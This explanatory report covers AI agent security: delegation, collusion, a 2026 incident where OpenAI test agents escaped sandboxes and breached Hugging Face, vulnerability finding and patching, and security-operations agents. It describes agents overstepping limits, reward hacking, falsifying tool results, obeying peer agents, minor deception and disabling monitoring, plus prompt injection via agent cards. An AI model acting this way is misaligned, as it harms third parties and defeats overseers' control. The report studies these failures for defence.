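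### When one agent hires another

Suppose the design firm's agent hires another company's translation agent to translate three payment reminders into German. The easiest way to give it the files is to share the owner's login, but the translation agent would then have all her permissions.

Signed delegation is safer. The owner, her agent and the translation agent each have an identifier, and the owner and her agent each have a secret key for signing statements. The owner signs a statement that her agent may read reminders and share them with translators until Friday. Her agent then signs a narrower statement that lets the translation agent read three particular reminders for an hour. When the translation agent requests a file, the file service checks both signatures and confirms that the owner's agent did not grant more access than it had.

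| Question | Shared login | Signed delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the action? | The logs show only the owner | The signatures lead from the translation agent back to the owner |
| Which permissions pass on? | All of them | Only those in the statement, and never more than the signer had |
| How does the owner revoke them? | She changes her password, which locks out her own agent too | She cancels the statement or lets it expire |

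Cancelling a statement works only if the file service checks for cancellations, and cancelling can't undo copies the translation agent has already made. A signature also shows who granted a permission, but not why. If a stranger's email hijacks the owner's agent, the agent can sign a valid statement that gives the stranger permission. The owner therefore needs to limit what her agent may delegate as well as what it may do.

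Today's protocols provide only part of this. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find each other through "agent cards" that describe their abilities and login requirements. Agents tend to trust these cards, so an attacker can put a prompt injection in one or imitate a legitimate agent's name. Lazer and colleagues describe a research system, BlockA2A, that gives agents from different companies verifiable identities, shared audit logs and a way to revoke access.

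*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes several NIST projects that were under way in April 2026. The AI Agent Standards Initiative had made agent authentication and identity central research topics. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence was consulting on a concept paper about how to identify agents and limit them to the access they need. COSAiS was adapting NIST's security controls to AI systems, including those with several agents, but the work was unfinished.

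### Trade-offs

Private communication between agents protects the people they work for. The design firm would not want a competitor, or perhaps even its software supplier, to read its agent's negotiations with a customer. But encrypting agents' messages also prevents outsiders from detecting collusion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes the balance between monitoring and privacy as unresolved.

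Agent identity involves a similar conflict between two security goals. The public-key systems that let honest agents prove who they are would also let colluding agents check that a hidden message came from a partner rather than an investigator. Identities still seem worth having, since investigators could hardly trace an action without them, but signed delegation does not protect against collusion.

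Other trade-offs are between security and usefulness. Lazer and colleagues call the performance lost to stricter controls a "multi-agent security tax", and paraphrasing in ChatDev is an extreme case. Agents that distrusted every other agent would be hard to infect, but they would also get little done together.

Some defenses protect agents without making them much less useful. Abdelnabi and colleagues built a set of filters for travel-planning agents that turned free-form requests into a fixed format, withheld any personal data the task didn't need and checked each action. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45% to zero, while the agents could still complete complex plans. The method suits travel planning because a designer can predict which data a booking requires. It would be harder to predict which data a team of agents needs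 for open-ended research.

### Are these just distributed-systems problems?

A security engineer could object that little of this is new. Worms were spreading between computers in the 1980s, and engineers have studied hidden channels between programs since the 1970s. Companies already sign, limit and revoke permissions between their services. Byzantine fault tolerance, a long-established theory, covers how a group of computers can reach agreement when some of them send false information. On this view, groups of agents need separate networks, narrow permissions and good logs, none of which requires a new research field.

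Some evidence suggests that ordinary security measures can address some of these risks. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents and found that, in one widely available tool, two supposedly independent test runs could exchange data under the default settings. Any competent administrator could have stopped this by switching off the receiving run's network access.

But the older methods rely on assumptions that may not hold for agents. An ordinary service can reject a message that doesn't fit its expected format, whereas an agent accepts almost any text and may act differently after reading it. Byzantine fault tolerance typically requires more than two-thirds of the computers to be honest, which is plausible if they fail independently. If all the agents run the same model, one message might mislead them all. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) argues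 that the risks of interaction cannot be explained by flaws in single agents alone, and Zhang and colleagues find that existing defences do not fully address group-level risks.

The hardest case for engineers is probably one with no intruder. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes a simulated market in which Syrnikov and colleagues had agents decide how much to produce. The agents came to collude, which kept prices high. Telling them not to collude had no measurable effect. Narrower permissions would not have helped either, because setting output was the agents' job. Collusion fell when the researchers added software that checked the agents' behaviour against published rules and penalised violations.

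## Can agents breach systems when nobody tells them to?

Agents can breach systems without being told to. In the clearest case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. No outsider had hijacked the agents, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack either company.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its customers' versions. The agents worked in sandboxes that were meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, but they got past both limits.

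### Who noticed, and when

The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents began leaving messages for each other and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw examples of both in late May |
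| 26 June to 4 July | Agents took administrator control of an internal OpenAI service, which then failed under their heavy use | On 27 June responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 5 to 7 July | They lost their message board when OpenAI replaced the service | OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing |
| 8 to 10 July | New agents reached the internet again and set up another message board | Testing continued |
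| 11 to 13 July | Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off their access |
| 16 to 17 July | Agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
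| 20 to 21 July | They lost their access as OpenAI shut the test down | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained passwords and keys for internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also misused a few outside accounts and an application that belonged to a customer of another cloud company. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

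Hugging Face found the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the attack. One is reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend. In training, a model receives rewards for successful work, and the behaviour that earned them becomes more likely. In one case OpenAI found, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model behind most of the attack.

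In July, the agents also had no need to disguise their cheating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task within hours. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was not using that check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

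The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. They found that about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications closely. If the classifications are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

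The agents' persistence at seemingly impossible tasks also contributed. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Some of them are impossible, because the flaw named in the task does not give access to the flag. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board.

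The third factor was unauthorised communication through the message board. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to settings where that tool was switched off. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the July board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work and shared what they found, so an agent that had failed alone could build on another's success.

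The last factor is that agents took on goals from each other. One agent paused after noting that its instructions covered only the test's target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked. A few refused to take part in the attack, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% joined.

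### Did the agents intend to do harm?

In transcripts that investigators read in August, many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. One agent acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts do not support early accounts, which suggested that the agents hardly understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were just completing a task, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support Carreira's account of the purpose.

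Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did. Some wrote that they had no way to report the problem, though they had not looked for one. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified tool results, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the automated scorer. Agents rarely tried to deceive people, and most attempts were minor, such as giving a harmful change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description.

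These findings come with unusual caveats. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from what they published. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They saw no sign that it misled them but could not rule it out.

The agents sometimes took actions even after recognising them as unauthorised. That is a security problem whether or not a model can intend anything in the sense that a person does, which can't be determined from the transcripts. Better instructions alone might achieve little, because the agents had already been told to use only the named flaw.

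### Smaller incidents at Anthropic

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, in ways nobody intended. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

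In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Both assessments seem fair. The tip apparently did little damage, but Anthropic could not have known that while it was unaware of the tip. A more believable tip might have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The case also shows that an agent can cause trouble outside its developer's systems without hacking skills, just by filling in a public form.

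### An unusual test, or an ordinary tendency?

OpenAI calls the July attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. The agents were also taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness that customers get. On this reading, the incident is weak evidence of how a customer's coding agent would behave.

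There is also good evidence that the underlying tendencies extend beyond hacking tests. In OpenAI's account, the first attempt to get around the limits came on 8 May, when an agent could not open the documents linked in a spreadsheet it had to complete. Four days later, an agent that lacked a scientific data file left the note that led to the first message board. Missing files and broken links are common in offices too. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, though customers get it with more safeguards. Anthropic's cases included internal use as well as tests.

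The unusual conditions probably explain the scale of the attack better than they explain the agents' behaviour. Few customers run thousands of agents for days on impossible tasks. But even a hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to the 700 attackers, would leave seven. Those seven would have had far less help from each other, though the main message board began with a single agent asking for advice.

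### Who is responsible?

No attacker was behind what happened in July, so responsibility depends mainly on whether OpenAI took enough care. The nearest thing to hijacking was agents accepting instructions from other agents, all of which OpenAI had started. By contrast, when an outsider hijacks an agent, the outsider intends the harm, and the agent's owner may share the blame for weak protection. When a criminal runs an offensive agent, the criminal is responsible.

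California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about their safety. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for a danger to the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards.

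Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI did not need to foresee the particular flaws the agents exploited to see that the test was dangerous, though it can fairly answer that nobody had known about those flaws. Responders had traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym on 27 June and found an internal service compromised on 5 July, and cybersecurity testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not understand the message board's significance, and accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Its argument that every lab faces this problem may not help it much, since a widely known problem is easier to foresee.

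On 23 July, two representatives in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. However, the bill's reporting requirement covers only events outside structured testing, so it might not have required OpenAI to report this incident.

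### Can any limits hold a capable agent?

The defences against hijacking that rely on software around the model assume that this software is secure. The July attack gives critics a strong reason to doubt this. Every sandbox is made of software, most software has flaws, and more capable models are better at finding them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly mundane.

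Adding barriers helps less than it might seem when many agents are trying to get through. Suppose an agent has to get past three independent barriers and has a 10% chance at each. Its chance of getting past all three is 1 in 1,000. But if 1,200 agents tried independently, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded, and that agent could then tell the others how.

People who favor limits can argue that OpenAI's were incomplete. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they all connected to a shared service that did. OpenAI was already using software to monitor the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. Still, a monitored barrier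 only has to hold until someone can respond. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Some limits also worked in July. Hugging Face's systems denied some of the agents' requests for wider access, and when the company revoked the stolen credentials, the remaining agents told each other that the credentials no longer worked. The incident is therefore poor evidence that limits are useless. But nobody had a complete set of limits in place, so it didn't test whether one would hold. Monitoring has weaknesses too. Boone reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

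OpenAI now plans to train models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. An agent that stops at a broken link will not go on to look for weaknesses in the sandbox. But the transcripts show that an agent may recognise that it should stop and carry on anyway, so training alone may not be enough. OpenAI also plans to use several independent limits, so that one failure does not expose everything. Stricter isolation can make it harder for agents to install the software they need, which is why OpenAI had connected the sandboxes to the shared service.

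## Can agents find and fix software flaws?

AI agents now find large numbers of real flaws in widely used software, and they can write patches for many of them. But finding flaws has sped up much more than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had counted 37,966 suspected flaws that its models had found in open-source software. The software's maintainers had released fixes for 629 of them.

Agents are strongest at the early steps of finding and fixing a software flaw. Someone first has to search the code, then confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, write and test a patch, and report the flaw to the maintainer. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the new version.

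### Finding a flaw and judging it

Suppose a photo viewer reads a picture's width and height from the start of a file and sets aside enough memory for a picture of that size. If the file contains more pixels than those dimensions allow, the viewer may write past the end of that memory. Usually the viewer would crash, but an attacker might be able to craft a file that takes control of it.

Security researchers have long searched for such errors by fuzzing, or running a program on millions of altered files and recording the crashes. Fuzzing works poorly when a program requires precise input, such as a compressed section that must unpack correctly. A language model can read the code, find that it never checks the picture's size, and write a file that meets the program's other requirements. Many agents combine the two methods, using the model to write files that reach parts of the code the fuzzer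 has missed.

To confirm the flaw, the agent runs the viewer on its file. A repeatable crash is good evidence of an error, though not that an attacker could exploit it. Google's CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws, also builds an exploit and runs it in a sandbox controlled by the customer, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Other flaws never cause a crash. If a website doesn't check who is requesting a file, it sends the file anyway, and the agent has to work out that the requester shouldn't have received it.

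Models have improved quickly at these first two steps. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Agents are worse at judging severity. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that people had checked 1,752 flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of those two ratings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German AI news site, cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Severity depends partly on how people use the software, which the code may not reveal. The photo viewer's flaw matters little if people open only their own pictures, but it matters a lot if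 a website runs the same code on pictures that strangers upload.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, was the first large controlled test of both finding and fixing software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition with a health research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the competition's design, code and results.

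The competition's organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model couldn't have memorised the answers. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. Seven of the 42 teams that entered each submitted a system that had to work for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Systems earned up to six points for a correct patch and up to two for proving that a flaw existed, with deductions for slow or inaccurate work.

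DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% found and 25% patched in the semifinal a year earlier. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

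DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but a task covers less than repairing a flaw. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by the second-place team, Trail of Bits, shows that a successful task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's report, or a set of linked findings. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates what a single good system would cost, because the seven teams duplicated much of each other's work, but it is a more realistic guide to the price of a fix than $152.

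Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws by ordinary fuzzing, without a language model. The models helped most with the rest, and six of the systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Reliability affected the scores even more. Two of the leading systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. The winner, Team Atlanta, kept running and finished almost 80% ahead of the runner-up.

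The finalists then turned to software in everyday use. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. All seven teams published their code, but other people have found the systems hard to use. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *OSS-CRS* that each system depended on cloud infrastructure that disappeared after the competition. They adapted Team Atlanta's system to run elsewhere and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three high-severity bugs.

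### Patches that pass the tests

An agent usually tests its patch by rebuilding the program, rerunning it on the file that caused the crash, and running the project's existing tests. A bad patch can pass all three checks. For example, a patch could stop a photo viewer from crashing by making it refuse every picture more than 2,000 pixels wide. If the project's test pictures are all smaller than that, no test would fail, but users would be unable to open larger pictures.

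Zhang and colleagues measured how often experts reject patches that pass automatic checks. They gave the planted flaws to Claude Code and to a simpler patching agent taken from Team Atlanta's system, both running on models from 2025. Experts read every patch that passed the checks and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the simpler agent's 57 (46%). Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a set number of rounds. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. One made an image program draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

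The two top-scoring systems in the competition did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems generally used extra checks, such as testing each patch against several crash-causing files, fuzzing the repaired program, or having a model criticise the patch. But even with a 16% error rate, a maintainer would still have to review every patch to find the bad ones.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two newer models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six serious flaws in real software for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study from the password manager company 1Password. Few of either model's patches closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. They conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, or to add or hide flaws, than to fix them.

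That conclusion seems too broad for six flaws that the researchers chose for their complexity. They also varied the accuracy and completeness of the information they gave the models, so the results may understate how well an agent handles a simple flaw with a clear report. Even the simple agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests usually repaired missing size checks and similar textbook errors. For complicated flaws, though, both studies give good reason to have someone who knows the program read the patch.

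### Found, confirmed, reported and fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos models for finding flaws. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged the project with another access programme into three tiers in October. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. The dashboard leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products, so it shows only part of what Glasswing has achieved.

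| Stage | Count on 2 November 2026 | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or possible flaw, before any review |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms have checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws, including some already known and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported | 5,087, in 680 projects | 1,862 that went through outside review and 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, which may include false alarms |
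| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Fixed | 629 | Flaws for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not users have installed it |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the suspected flaws they reviewed, but it would be a mistake to apply that rate to the other 31,590. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, a software supply company, gave this warning about an earlier, smaller set of reviews. The firms probably didn't get a random sample, so the rate may mainly reflect the best candidates.

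VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the harshest review of these numbers. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger, a list that lets outsiders check later what Anthropic had found and when. Poireault (2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*: 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 more had gone to maintainers, 193 were awaiting a report, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

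VulnCheck estimates that maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, while Anthropic puts the share at about 12%. According to KIberblick, Anthropic's total of 629 fixed flaws includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied, and only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's figure therefore seems the better measure of repairs, but even by that measure nearly nine in ten reported flaws have no patch.

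Timing explains part of the gap. VulnCheck counted about 2,300 fixed or reported flaws in September and about 5,100 in November, so more than half of the reports were at most about two months old. But timing can't explain all of it, because the older reports had been waiting longer and the number marked fixed rose only from 202 to 217 over the same period.

VulnCheck also treats the sudden rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. This appears to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The rise is therefore less worrying as evidence about attackers, but it is bad news for maintainers, since Anthropic says many of the duplicates were findings it had already reported.

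Google has one agent, Big Sleep, that searches for flaws and another, CodeMender, that fixes them. In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. Two months later, it credited CodeMender with 72 fixes to open-source projects over the previous six months. Both figures are too old to compare fairly with Anthropic's. Google has since extended its use of AI to its own products, and its *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes automated discovery, sorting and patching of flaws in the Chrome browser.

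OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. In June 2026 OpenAI expanded the programme with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for defenders, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. It also launched Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects deal with flaws. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, though that figure doesn't measure how many flaws have been fixed.

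A case from October better shows what a repair involves. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announcement describes how the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while OpenAI spent two months coordinating researchers and companies such as Cloudflare, which prepared protections before the flaws became public. Few projects get that much help. Large software companies have engineers who know the code and a direct way to send updates to users, but many open-source projects have neither.

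### Why fixing takes longer

A company can search for flaws faster by running more agents, but it can't as easily find more people who understand a particular program. Anthropic says that human review is the step that limits its pace, and that it and its partners have confirmed flaws they have not had time to report. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

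The amount of work depends on how many reports are wrong. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of an early version of the scanner, in which security testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical. They judged 85 worth reporting, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one false.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had a very different experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left at least nine undecided. In May, hours of checking had reduced five supposedly confirmed flaws to one of low severity.

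A likely reason for the difference is that people have already searched curl thoroughly. If a scanner raises ten false alarms in every project, 10% of its reports will be wrong in a neglected project where it finds 90 real flaws, but 67% will be wrong in a well-kept project where it finds five. Stenberg may also define vulnerabilities more strictly than the testers did. In either case, a maintainer can learn little from an average accuracy rate about the reports she will get.

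Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This keeps the private channel free for serious flaws. But if someone underrates a flaw, attackers can read about it before there is a patch.

Deadlines add to the pressure on maintainers. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the maintainer a fixed period before they publish it, partly so that the maintainer can't ignore the report. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this period from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for others. Anthropic may allow another 14 days if a maintainer is making progress. It also promises to include a candidate patch where it has one and to agree on a manageable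 pace before sending a project large numbers of reports. Unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner have no fixed deadline.

Attackers with similar models may find the same flaw while users wait, which is a good reason for shorter deadlines. But a shorter deadline won't make a maintainer work faster if she already has more reports than she can read. She might accept an agent's patch after a quick look, which would be risky because many of those patches are wrong.

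Users also need time to install a patch, so Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after the patch is released before publishing full technical details. That may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital or water company may run old, heavily customised equipment that it can't easily test a patch on, or can't patch at all. Theori, the security company that came third in the AI Cyber Challenge, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how Theori's system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission.

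The finalists have had more success with the makers of such equipment. Trail of Bits has worked with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices, and says the project has fixed many of them. If the maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting a device, however, finding another flaw may achieve little, because the owner can only replace the device, isolate it from the network or watch it for signs of attack.

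### Does mass discovery do more harm than good?

The strongest argument against these programmes is that they overload volunteers and leave a growing number of known flaws unrepaired. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says maintainers face a flood of reports just as exploits are becoming cheaper to make. Attackers can also study a new patch to attack anyone who hasn't installed it, and *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that software can now do this without human help. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for anyone to check its account.

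Defenders of the programmes can answer that the flaws existed before anyone reported them. Leaving them alone would be safe only if nobody else could find them, and the PHP case shows that two firms can find the same critical flaw independently. Some maintainers also welcome the reports. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, told Pogorelec that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

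There is little evidence so far that Anthropic's discoveries have helped attackers. VulnCheck identified 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had discovered and found that attackers had exploited only two. The low count also gives some support to VulnCheck's view that many of the discoveries are unimportant. But it doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities attackers would have exploited if nobody had patched them, and it excludes flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet published.

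The complaint about volunteers is harder to answer, but it is mainly about how companies report flaws. KIberblick runs its own AI search, checks every finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. The sample is small and self-reported, and the projects may have been unusually responsive. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's 12% suggests that a company with a limited security budget might get more flaws fixed by paying people to check reports and help with repairs than by running another search.

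## Can agents watch for attacks and respond to them?

AI agents can already do much of the routine work of investigating security alerts, and analysts who use them generally seem to work faster. Agents are less reliable at deciding that an alert is harmless, and those that can act on live systems often interfere with healthy ones.

### The work of a security operations centre

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Computers, login services and network equipment send it logs of their activity, and detection software raises an alert when a log entry matches a suspicious pattern. Analysts triage the alerts, closing the harmless ones and passing the rest on for investigation. If someone has broken in, the team contains the intrusion, for instance by disconnecting a computer, then removes whatever the intruder left behind and restores the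 systems.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe triage at a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts during a 14-month study. If an alert reports, for example, that a computer on the network has contacted a suspicious outside address, the analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, finds out which device was using that internal address at the time, and identifies the device's owner. Each lookup uses a different system and depends on the result of the one before. Analysts spend much of a shift copying details between browser tabs and only a small part of it judging whether an intrusion is real.

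| Task | What an agent can do | What it needs access to | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting records | Search several systems and put the results together | Logs, which often contain personal data | A gap in the records can hide an attack |
| Sorting alerts | Close harmless alerts and pass on the rest | Logs, lists of devices and owners, the alert queue | A few minutes for a false alarm; a wrongly closed alert may leave an intruder unnoticed |
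| Investigating | Work out how the intruder got in and what they reached | Files and accounts on the affected computers | The team may clean up only part of the intrusion |
| Containing | Disconnect a computer, block an address, reset an account | Power to change live systems | A working service may stop |
| Recovering | Plan the clean-up, remove malicious files, restore backups | Administrator rights and backups | Lost data or evidence, or a way back in for the intruder |

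### Analysts with and without an agent

The most detailed controlled study comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts sort emails that employees had reported as suspicious. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain comes from the agent closing emails it considers harmless, so analysts spend no time on them. Bono calculated this effect afterwards, because the analysts in the trial read every email in their queues.

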